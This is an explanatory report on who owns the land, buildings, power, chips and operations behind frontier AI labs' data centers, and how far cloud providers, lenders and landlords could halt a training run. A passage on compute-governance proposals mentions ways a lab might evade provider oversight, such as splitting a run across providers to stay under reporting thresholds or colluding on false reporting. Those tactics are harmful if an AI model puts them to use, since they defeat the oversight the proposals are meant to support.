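# AI labs with their own data centers: what control cloud providers lose and what outsiders keep

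## What is there to control in an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A lab, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI (now part of SpaceX), needs tens of thousands of them for one large model. Labs have mostly rented them from cloud providers, companies that own or operate computers and rent them out under their own terms, which may limit what customers do with them. Some labs are now moving to dedicated clusters, which are computers that serve only one customer, whoever owns them. The best-known are xAI's Colossus in Memphis and the Stargate sites that OpenAI uses.

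A lab often owns only part of what people call its own data center. Colossus, for example, started in a former appliance factory that xAI leased, according to Glenn Lockwood, whose website collects technical notes on large computing clusters. In many cases, the company that uses the computing capacity does not own the assets that supply it (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). The owners of those assets may have leverage over the lab, meaning they can make it change course by using, or threatening to use, a right. How much leverage an outsider has depends on which asset it holds and what its contract allows.

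### The five layers

A data center has five layers that can each have a separate owner: land, building, power supply, chips and daily operation.

The landowner may have nothing to do with computing. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, the infrastructure company Lancium owns the land, according to the industry directory entry *Lancium* by Baxtel. Crusoe, a data center developer, has a ground lease, under which a tenant rents bare land and puts up its own building. Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), a law firm that acts for Crusoe, says it negotiated one for the company in October 2024.

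The building layer is the shell plus the cooling plant and wiring that make it fit for computers. Some landlords provide only this layer and rent it out as a "powered shell", which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes as a powered structure into which tenants bring their own servers and processors. A building can also have several owners. Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with funds of the investment firm Blue Owl for the first 206 megawatts at Abilene, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025).

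Power includes the utility that sells the electricity, the substation that brings it in, and any generators on the site. Baxtel lists AEP Texas as the Abilene utility and Lancium as owner of the electrical infrastructure. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) describes Lancium's role as limited to that infrastructure. Elsewhere, developers plan to get some or all of their power without a utility. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites surveyed in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, will run on their own gas plants.

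Most of the money goes to chips. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt training campus at $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment, so about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total is hardware. Cleary Gottlieb's totals are lower, at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt including servers, compared with about $41 million on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. But the firm also puts the physical and electrical infrastructure at only 30 to 50 percent of the cost. At Abilene the chips belong to Oracle, a cloud provider, and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, the investor and writer M.G. Siegler says OpenAI did not buy them from Nvidia itself because it had neither the $40 billion nor a place to put them.

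Operation is the daily work of keeping the coolant moving, replacing failed parts and deciding which machines run which job. One company may look after the building while another administers the computers. At a planned campus in Childress County, Texas, Lancium owns the land and will manage the energy infrastructure, and Crusoe will build and operate the site for a technology company that EnergyCapital HTX does not name. Other sites involve fewer companies. In Milam County, Texas, the SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy is building and operating a Stargate site and plans to fund most of its power, and SoftBank is to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI.

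### What a training run needs from them

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over a very long series of small steps. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that in each step, every GPU works on its own slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model at the same moment. If one part is slow, the rest sit idle until it finishes. A run often lasts weeks or months, and a single failed GPU can halt all of it, as *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, points out.

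Such halts are common. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, estimates that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91 percent chance of a breakdown in any three-hour period, counting GPU faults alone. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), Meta's 54-day training cycle for Llama 3 was interrupted about every three hours, or more than 400 times.

Engineers cope with failures by saving checkpoints, copies of the training job's complete state from which it can resume. *PHOENIX* (2026) gives the time needed to repeat lost work as R × t, where R is the number of steps since the last checkpoint and t is the time each step takes. If a lab saves every 200 steps and each step takes ten seconds, a failure destroys at most about 33 minutes of work. Restarting also takes time because the chips must reconnect to one another; *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs.

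An outsider who could interrupt a training run for an hour would have almost no leverage, because a lab that copes with several stops a day loses little from one more. A stop matters only if it lasts and the lab can't move the run elsewhere. A lab with a copy of its latest checkpoint at another site, and enough suitable chips there, can resume roughly where it left off. Microsoft says it has connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that one job can run across both. Losing one site would then mean losing only part of a cluster. Microsoft's announcement describes the design but includes no test of a site dropping out mid-run.

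The effects of losing a layer vary widely. Losing power stops the computers at once unless the site has another source. In Atlanta, Microsoft left out on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs because it trusts the grid there to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for less than an hour of outage a year, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). At Abilene, developers applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5-megawatt gas plant as backup, according to Lockwood. Epoch AI puts the full campus at 824 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, so the plant could power less than half of that equipment.

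A cooling failure is nearly as abrupt. In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and shut down several buildings for days, Tom's Hardware reported. No company was exercising a right against another, so the outage is a fair measure of the disruption an operator could cause just by stopping work. Tom's Hardware reported that it also soured relations between Oracle and Crusoe, though both companies said they were still cooperating well. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that it soured relations between OpenAI and Crusoe.

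If the owner of the chips removes or disables them, the training run on them stops, and the lab keeps only what it has copied elsewhere. When a lease on land or a building ends, a tenant who refuses to leave can keep training until someone locks the doors or cuts the power.

Training also tolerates delay better than serving customers does. A lab can resume a training run next month, but customers using a finished model notice an outage within seconds and may switch to another provider. Where the same chips do both jobs, the potential loss of revenue may matter more to the lab than the interruption to training.

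### The words in the contracts

Nearly all of these rights come from leases and loans, and a few terms recur in them. A covenant is a promise in a loan or lease to do or not do something. A trigger is an event, such as a missed payment, that lets a party use a contractual right. A party that breaches the contract usually has a cure period, which is time to fix the breach before the other side may act. If it does not fix the breach in that time, it is in default, and the other side can use its remedies. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent.

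A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual pattern. Investors put in equity, the vehicle borrows the rest and builds or buys the data center, and a large technology company signs a long lease whose payments service the debt. This keeps most of the debt off the technology company's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support financing on this scale alone, so they in effect use the big cloud companies' credit when they rent machines from them.

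An invented example shows how the terms fit together. A developer and an investment fund set up Quarry Road LLC, a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows $900 million from a bank and builds one data center. Quarry Road rents the building to a lab, Marlow, for fifteen years at $10 million a month. The lease is triple-net, so Marlow also pays for taxes, insurance and repairs. One covenant requires Marlow to keep at least $200 million in cash. The cure period is five days for missed rent and thirty days for any other breach.

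In March Marlow pays its rent four days late. The missed payment is a trigger, but Quarry Road can't act on it because Marlow paid within the cure period. In September Marlow's cash falls to $150 million, which breaks its covenant even though the rent is up to date. Unless Marlow finds another $50 million within thirty days, it will be in default and Quarry Road may end the lease. But Quarry Road repays the bank out of Marlow's rent, so without a tenant it may miss an installment, which would give the bank a trigger against Quarry Road. The bank may then end up deciding who gets the building, even though Marlow never signed anything with it.

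### Four questions for every outsider

A right on paper can be worth very little in practice. Whether a landlord, a lender, a chip maker, a power company or a permit authority has any real hold on a lab comes down to these:

1. What triggers the right?
2. How long does the right take to work?
3. Can its holder act physically, or must it go to court?
4. What would acting cost the holder?

Equipment leases are a good place to try them out, because the default rules are public. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on business transactions that US states adopt with local changes, and New York's version has a part on leases of goods, which would cover leased servers. (It does not cover land or buildings, and a contract that sells computing time without handing over any machines may fall outside it too.)

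The New York State Senate's *Lessor's Remedies* (2014) lists the defaults that let a lessor act. If a lessee misses a payment, wrongfully rejects the goods or repudiates the lease, the lessor may cancel the lease, take the goods back and claim damages. The section contains no cure period, so a lessee that wants one has to negotiate it. For any other breach, the lessor has the rights that the lease provides. Unless the lease says otherwise, it can also use the full set of remedies, but only if the breach substantially impairs the value of the lease to the lessor. For a lesser breach, it can recover only its loss. A lab that pays on time but breaks a minor covenant might therefore owe some money and keep its machines. None of the triggers in the section depends on what the lessee computes, so a lessor that cares about that has to put terms about it in the lease.

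Recovering equipment through the courts is generally slower than taking it directly. After a default, a lessor may repossess the goods, or leave them in place and make them unusable, without a court order if it can do so without a breach of the peace, under the New York State Senate's *Lessor's Right to Possession of Goods* (2014). The New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default* gives a matching right to a lender that holds the equipment as collateral. Creditors in general rarely sue for a debt, because suing is slow and expensive, and prefer to take the collateral, according to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Rights of Creditor on Default and Disposition after Repossession*. Speed matters more with AI chips. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of a GPU at around seven years, though some think it could be as little as three, so a year of litigation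 would use up between a seventh and a third of that life. But the chips sit in a guarded building that probably belongs to someone else, and a lessor who meets a locked gate and a guard may have no peaceful way to take them.

Informed people differ most on how much a landlord would lose by evicting a tenant. Those who think the loss would be high point out that many projects depend on a single tenant in a building made to that tenant's needs. A landlord who evicts that tenant loses the rent that pays its own lenders and has to find someone else who wants the building, which is why Cleary Gottlieb tells investors to look hard at the market for re-leasing. But the firm also reports an argument that developers with power already secured now have more bargaining strength than the giant cloud companies that rent from them. If so, a replacement tenant may be waiting, and eviction is a much more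 believable threat. The answer depends mainly on how scarce powered buildings are when the tenant defaults, which can change during a fifteen-year lease.

A right to be paid gives its holder less control over a lab than a right to stop the computers, even when the same default triggers both. A claim for unpaid rent or damages may frighten a lab that is short of cash, but a lab with enough money can pay it, or contest it for years, and keep training throughout. Repossessing the machines, disabling them or cutting their power would halt the work whether or not the lab could pay.

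Refusing future supply also differs from withdrawing what the lab already has, and is usually easier. Under New York's rules, for example, a lessor that discovers its lessee is insolvent may refuse to deliver for that reason alone, but it can take back goods the lessee already has only if there is a default. Refusal doesn't affect the current run. It hurts the lab later, and the faster the lab is growing, the more it hurts. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene show computing equipment growing from 206 megawatts in December 2025 to 618 in September 2026. If Oracle had been free to stop deliveries at the start of 2026 and had done so, OpenAI would have lost nothing it was using at the time, but by September it would have had a third of the capacity it actually received.

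## What hold did cloud providers have over AI labs, and what has loosened it?

A cloud provider can put pressure on a lab it hosts much faster than a supplier can by refusing future deliveries. The provider usually owns and operates the chips, so its staff can lock the lab out by disabling its account, without needing physical access or a court order. A lab that rented all its computing from one provider, as OpenAI roughly did for years, could not continue a training run after that.

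### What the standard terms allow

Cloud providers publish terms for ordinary customers, but a lab that spends billions negotiates its own contract, usually in private. The public terms therefore mainly show what a provider asks for when the customer has no bargaining power.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" under its June 2026 customer agreement. Some of the triggers are financial, such as a missed payment or bankruptcy, but others are much broader. AWS may act if it reasonably determines that a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A dangerous training run could plausibly fit either description.

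The cure period gives the customer less protection than it would in a typical lease. AWS can suspend the service first, and the customer owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period. The customer then has 30 days to fix the problem before AWS may end the contract. If the problem can't be fixed, AWS can end the contract immediately. It can also do so immediately to comply with the law or a government request, or for any reason with 30 days' notice.

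Besides losing time, a lab that kept its only checkpoints on AWS could lose a whole training run if AWS terminated its account for cause. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days and lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve it, but it makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. AWS would risk little in damages if it suspended a customer by mistake, because its agreement excludes claims for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and caps most other claims at twelve months' payments. Its main risk would be losing the customer's future business.

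When Google Cloud suspends a project for breaking its rules, it just as abruptly shuts down the running workloads and locks the users out. Its acceptable use policy of October 2025, since replaced, barred customers from using the service to "engage in, promote, or encourage illegal activity", among other things. Google's standard contract has traditionally given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of that policy but allowed immediate suspension in emergencies. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in such documents, recorded a revision in September 2026 that widened the grounds for suspension to cover customers Google considers a financial or behavioral risk.

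Microsoft's standard terms for Azure, its cloud business, have long been a little gentler. They require Microsoft to give reasonable notice before suspending a customer for breaking the acceptable use policy, unless it believes it must act immediately. A provider worried enough to stop a training run would probably think the matter urgent enough to skip the notice.

### Customers who lost their service

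In the best-known cut-off, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day and a half's notice before suspending its hosting. Amazon sent the notice on January 9, 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, because Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, but on January 21 a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back in mid-February on another company's machines, after about five weeks offline.

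Microsoft moved more slowly with a more powerful customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and about seven weeks later its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's files. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings off Azure.

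Neither customer was training a frontier model, and no cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab over a training run. That is weak evidence about how much leverage the providers had, since a threat that worked would probably stay private. But the providers also had good reason not to try, because stopping a partner's training run would damage their own investment. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also resell its Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

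### The plan to make cloud providers a checkpoint

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that governments use this power by adapting the rules that make banks identify their clients and report suspicious ones. A compute provider would check any customer whose usage passed a set number of calculations. It could count the calculations without seeing the customer's code or data, because it already bills by the chip and the hour. The provider would get warnings as a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks. The government could also direct a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that broke the rules.

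Their main argument for using the cloud was that access to it is reversible. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control what its buyer does with it, whereas a provider can restrict a rented chip at any stage. They also thought that it was impractical for most AI developers to run their own data centers, and that it was in America's interest for developers to keep renting.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further by proposing four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record how much computing each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and the kind of work they were running. As enforcers, they would limit or end access for customers who broke the rules.

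Providers can easily enforce rules against a whole account, and the authors rated this highly feasible because providers already do it. Enforcing rules against one particular model is much harder. Providers can probably tell a large training run from a service answering customers by looking at signals such as network traffic and chip use, but they can't identify which model is running without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider worried about one model might therefore have to choose between cutting off the lab and doing nothing, unless the lab cooperated.

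The legal side was less developed. Heim and colleagues examined President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a test case and found that it let the government require providers to limit access only for foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Halting a domestic lab's training run would have needed new legal authority. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the legal basis they had hoped to build on. Today, a provider that wanted to stop a run would have to rely on its contract, and would decide for itself whether to do so.

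Both papers discuss the possibility that a lab might own its computers. Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme might cover companies' in-house computing, but thought this would probably need additional presidential authority. Heim and colleagues said a company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use internal. They also warned that a provider and developer that are the same firm, or closely tied, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, because both gain from fast progress. They proposed remedies including outside scrutiny, a whistleblower program, licenses for providers and limits on the closest partnerships.

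Those remedies would help with record keeping and verification, which inspectors can check from outside. They would do much less for enforcement, because a lab that is its own provider would have to cut off its own computing. A government could order the lab to stop, but it would then be regulating the lab directly, without the advantage of a second company that could cut off the lab's access.

### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI shrank

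In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to train anywhere else, so Microsoft controlled both the machines OpenAI was using and those it would need next.

Exclusivity was the first of these to go. In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. When OpenAI wanted more computers, it could go to a rival only if Microsoft declined to supply them. Microsoft still had influence over how fast and where OpenAI grew, but it had to commit its own money and buildings each time it wanted to keep a rival out.

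In October 2025, as part of the agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it block OpenAI's deals with others. In return, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

The most recent change concerned where OpenAI sells its products, not where it trains them. Until April 2026, Microsoft had exclusive rights to some of OpenAI's sales through the cloud. Microsoft (2026) then announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud provider, though they would normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap; the share is 20 percent, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The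 announcement gives no new figure for OpenAI's Azure purchases, so the $250 billion figure from October 2025, less whatever OpenAI has spent since, remains the best public measure of them.

OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before the April announcement (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), and it was using Oracle's chips at Abilene. In February 2026 it had added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the news site index.vn. Microsoft can still suspend OpenAI's work on Azure if its contract gives it grounds. Its other remaining rights are mostly to money and copies of the technology, and neither would stop a training run at another company's site.

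### Anthropic's mix of suppliers

Anthropic never had an arrangement as tight as OpenAI's, and its IPO filings have made its contracts easier to examine than any other lab's. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the newsletter writer Sean (2026) took these minimums from the version filed on November 2, 2026, and calculated the yearly averages himself.

| Provider | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | Condition |
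|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Same, and Anthropic can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

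The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Google's is the largest, at less than 14 percent of the total. That somewhat understates Google's importance, because Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of obligations. Including that purchase would raise Google's share to about a quarter.

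Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, under a deal that either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

Anthropic also plans sites of its own. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion program to build data centers in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack. Anthropic described the sites as custom-built for its work, which makes them dedicated clusters but does not establish who owns the land, the buildings or the chips. The listing documents also include plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the company's commitments run to 2045, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported, long after the three cloud contracts end.

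Anthropic still regards the big providers as a risk. It warned investors in its filing that AWS, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and could limit or reprice its access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*. They could do this without breaking a contract, by refusing or repricing Anthropic's next order.

### Owning computers or buying from several sellers

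Labs have weakened their cloud providers' hold in two ways that are often confused. One is to own and run the chips at a site, which removes the cloud provider from that site altogether. The other is to rent from several providers, each of which can still switch off its own machines but can no longer shut down all of the lab's computing.

So far, signing with several cloud providers has loosened their hold more than building data centers has. OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold by signing with Oracle, Amazon and Google, and at Abilene it replaced one cloud provider with another at the chip layer. Anthropic's three big cloud contracts are already running, while much of its own building program still lies ahead. The main exception is xAI, which assembled its main training cluster, Colossus, itself, so no large provider ever had a hold on that cluster.

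Spreading work across suppliers gives a lab limited protection during a training run, though, because a run normally uses one kind of chip in one place. If Google cut Anthropic off, the runs on Google's machines would stop immediately, however many other suppliers Anthropic had. Those suppliers would only affect how quickly it recovered. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Engineers can load a checkpoint onto a different type of chip, but they first need software that runs well on it, which can take a lot of work for a very large model.

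The lab would also need free machines, and Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its supply. But Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, so a lab in trouble could drop lesser experiments to free machines for its main training run. I expect a cut-off by one large supplier would delay a lab by weeks or months, which is painful but would not stop it from training altogether.

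A lab that owns and operates its chips has no cloud provider that could act as a check on dangerous development. When a lab instead spreads its work among several providers, each can still cut off the computing it supplies, and a government could in principle get all of them to act together. But each provider sees only part of what the lab is doing. Heim and colleagues warned that developers might split a training run among providers to stay under a reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim noted that antitrust law might restrict the information sharing that would expose this.

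### Do the big commitments still bind the labs?

The main objection is that labs have promised the clouds so much money that they can't really leave. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported from an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus that about 80 percent of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity. The amended filing has a higher total because Anthropic has signed more deals and the two documents count commitments differently.

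The spending promises do make leaving expensive. If Anthropic planned to spend exactly its minimum with Amazon and then moved half the work to its own data centers, it would still owe Amazon $55 billion for that half, on top of the cost of the new sites. Anthropic can afford its obligations for now. It has $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026, and Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. But the amount due is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so Anthropic depends on continued growth or new funding. If growth stalled, the clouds would be among its largest creditors.

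However, the minimums don't give Amazon any say over what Anthropic trains there or anywhere else. To stop a run, Amazon would need a separate right to suspend the service. If it cut Anthropic off without good grounds and didn't restore the service, Anthropic could cancel, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. The $110 billion is about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion in signed future business that AWS reported at the end of September 2026.

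So the commitments constrain the provider as well as the lab. They give Anthropic a strong reason to stay and Amazon a strong reason to keep the machines running, at least while Anthropic pays. If Anthropic broke the contract, however, it would have no right to cancel and might still owe the minimum while locked out. Amazon would also have less to lose by locking out a customer that had stopped paying.

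## Who owns what at Colossus and the Stargate sites?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each control the machines they rent to Anthropic, so it is easy to see who could switch them off. It is harder to tell at Colossus and the Stargate sites, where more companies own or control part of the operation and the lab may have a contract with only one of them.

The registration documents a company files to sell shares to the US public are more reliable than press releases, because the company can be sued over false statements in them. But they can be vague about individual buildings, and local reporting on a property sale is sometimes a better guide to who holds the title.

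### How Colossus grew

xAI started out renting. Elon Musk, who founded the company, wrote in July 2024 that it had trained its Grok 2 model on 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at Oracle. The two companies had been discussing a much bigger deal, but the talks ended without one. Musk said xAI would build its next cluster itself because it had to be faster than any other AI company.

The first Colossus building is a former Electrolux oven factory of about 785,000 square feet on Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis. Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that buys disused industrial property, acquired it in 2023 and reportedly leases it to xAI. Neither company has published the lease. xAI installed the computers and had the first cluster running in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 2026 version of its filing for its first public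 share sale. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site.

Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s. At a typical price of around $30,000 each, they would have cost about $3 billion, far more than an old factory is worth. In July 2025 Musk said it had 230,000 GPUs.

For its second site, Colossus II, xAI bought property instead of renting it. In March 2025 an affiliate paid about $80 million for a roughly million-square-foot warehouse on Tulane Road in Memphis, according to local reports, and xAI also acquired about 100 acres next to it. Another affiliate then took over a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In December 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought a third building for computers. SpaceX now gives two addresses for Colossus II, one on Tulane Road and one on Stateline Road in Southaven, so the data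 center has to satisfy the authorities of both states.

In the first version of its registration statement, from May 2026, SpaceX put the "nameplate" draw of its AI computers, roughly the power they are rated to use, at 0.3 gigawatts for 2024, 0.8 for 2025 and 1 by the end of March 2026. The next phase of Colossus II should add 0.4 gigawatts. In the June version, SpaceX put the capacity it rents to Anthropic at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites. The total number of chips there must be higher, because SpaceX is also training its own Grok-5 model at Colossus II.

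### What SpaceX's filings establish

SpaceX absorbed xAI on February 2, 2026, and its accounts now combine the two. SpaceX tells investors that it owns and operates "what we believe to be the largest AI training data center clusters on Earth". A cluster is a set of networked computers, so the claim covers the chips and their daily operation, and it could be true even if SpaceX rented every building.

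SpaceX is less definite about the property. In its list of facilities, it says only that it operates the data centers in Memphis and Southaven, but it describes its AI headquarters in Palo Alto as being under a long-term lease. It also discusses launch sites that it leases from the federal government. The lack of any mention of a lease for Memphis is weak evidence of ownership against the reports about the old factory. SpaceX also tells investors that none of its properties is individually material, partly because of "the long-term timetables for renewal". Renewal implies that SpaceX rents some of its sites, but the remark also covers its rocket factories and launch pads.

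SpaceX's balance sheet doesn't show what it owns at Colossus either. The company reported $53.9 billion of property, plant and equipment, after depreciation, at the end of March 2026, up from $42.6 billion three months earlier and $21.1 billion at the end of 2024. The total grew alongside Colossus, but it also includes rockets, satellites, factories and launch pads, so the value of the data centers can't be determined from it.

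A company's balance sheet can also include assets that belong to someone else. Under US accounting rules, a company that rents a machine for most of the machine's useful life normally records it as an asset, with a matching debt. Accountants call this a finance lease. SpaceX's balance sheet combines debt and finance leases in one line, and some of the chips at Colossus reportedly belong to a vehicle set up by the investment firm Valor, which leases them to xAI. The $53.9 billion could therefore overstate what SpaceX owns outright.

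Ownership of the power supply is also mixed. SpaceX says Colossus buys electricity from the grid when it can and otherwise uses its own generators and batteries. It describes the gas plant that can run Colossus II as self-built. But Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines, told its investors in 2025 that it held 50.1 percent of a joint venture with an xAI affiliate to supply power.

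### Who controls SpaceX

Musk's control of the company that runs Colossus is much better documented than the company's property. According to SpaceX, he would have about 82.4 percent of shareholder votes after the share sale, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, or five of the planned eight. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he would hold about 91.6 percent of the class.

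Outside shareholders therefore have almost no leverage over what xAI trains. They could sue the directors for breaching their legal duties, but that is slow, and selling their shares wouldn't stop the training.

Two SpaceX directors have relevant outside interests. Antonio Gracias founded and runs Valor, which is behind some of the chips SpaceX leases, and SpaceX does not list him as an independent director. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, which is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and a rival to xAI. Both would hold Class B seats, so Musk could remove either of them with his own votes, with or without cause. Valor could therefore learn of a problem early through Gracias's seat, but could not use the seat to impose a solution.

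### Abilene: four companies between OpenAI and the ground

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, announced Stargate as a plan to spend $500 billion on US data centers over four years. Stargate works more like a brand than a single owner, and reports on the six sites below don't name the joint venture as the owner of any layer.

Crusoe began building the Abilene site in June 2024, before the Stargate brand existed, on land owned by Lancium. Crusoe's joint venture with Blue Owl's funds started with the first two buildings, and in May 2025 the partners raised their total funding to $15 billion, enough for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. According to press reports, Oracle leased the buildings for 15 years and planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for them. OpenAI buys the computing from Oracle and has no publicly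 reported lease with Crusoe or contract with Lancium.

Those chip and power figures roughly agree. Epoch AI's 824 megawatts for the finished campus works out to about two kilowatts for each of the 400,000 GPUs, close to what a GB200 rack uses per GPU. The partners had hoped to finish by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's count for September 2026 is 618 megawatts, three-quarters of the final figure, or about six of the eight buildings. Oracle and OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand further at Abilene.

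At Oracle's 2026 AI World conference, OpenAI's suppliers Nvidia and Oracle announced that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Abilene site and served it to users from there. They said the model ran on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200.

The companies making this claim sold the chips and the service, so they had a reason to play up Abilene's role. They also quoted Sreekanth Pothanis, an OpenAI engineering leader, but he discussed what the next generation of Nvidia chips would do for OpenAI and didn't repeat the claim about Astra.

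The site's power capacity makes the announcement plausible, though. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 130 kilowatts, so 100,000 GPUs need around 180 megawatts. Abilene already had 206 megawatts in December 2025, well before Astra came out. The announcement doesn't rule out that OpenAI did some of the work elsewhere, such as the early experiments or the later stages of training. But if it is even mostly right, OpenAI trained its best model on computers it didn't own, in buildings it didn't lease, and Oracle could have cut off its access at any point in the run.

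### The other sites that Oracle leases

Oracle plays the same part at three more of the sites, each with a different developer.

Vantage Data Centers is the developer in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene. In August 2025 it announced a ten-building campus there on 1,200 acres, with 1.4 gigawatts of power and a cost of more than $25 billion. Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI the user. Vantage may also be tied to OpenAI through its owners. Funds run by the investment firm DigitalBridge are among Vantage's main owners, and in December 2025 DigitalBridge agreed to sell itself to SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

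Related Digital, part of the property group Related Companies, is developing the Michigan site in Saline Township, southwest of Ann Arbor. OpenAI, Oracle and Related announced it in October 2025 with three large buildings and more than a gigawatt of capacity. Blue Owl, which had invested in the Abilene site, had been in talks to fund this one too but stayed out, according to reports from December 2025. So a landlord's financial backer can change before a site opens without the lab having any say. An Oracle subsidiary holds the electricity contract with the local utility, DTE Energy, so OpenAI gets its power as well as its building through Oracle.

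The New Mexico site would be the largest of the three if it grows as planned. It is in Doña Ana County, near the Mexican border, and its developers are BorderPlex Digital Assets and Stack Infrastructure. Stack belongs to funds that Blue Owl manages, so those funds have a stake in the buildings at both Abilene and New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September 2026, lists the site as still under construction, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them.

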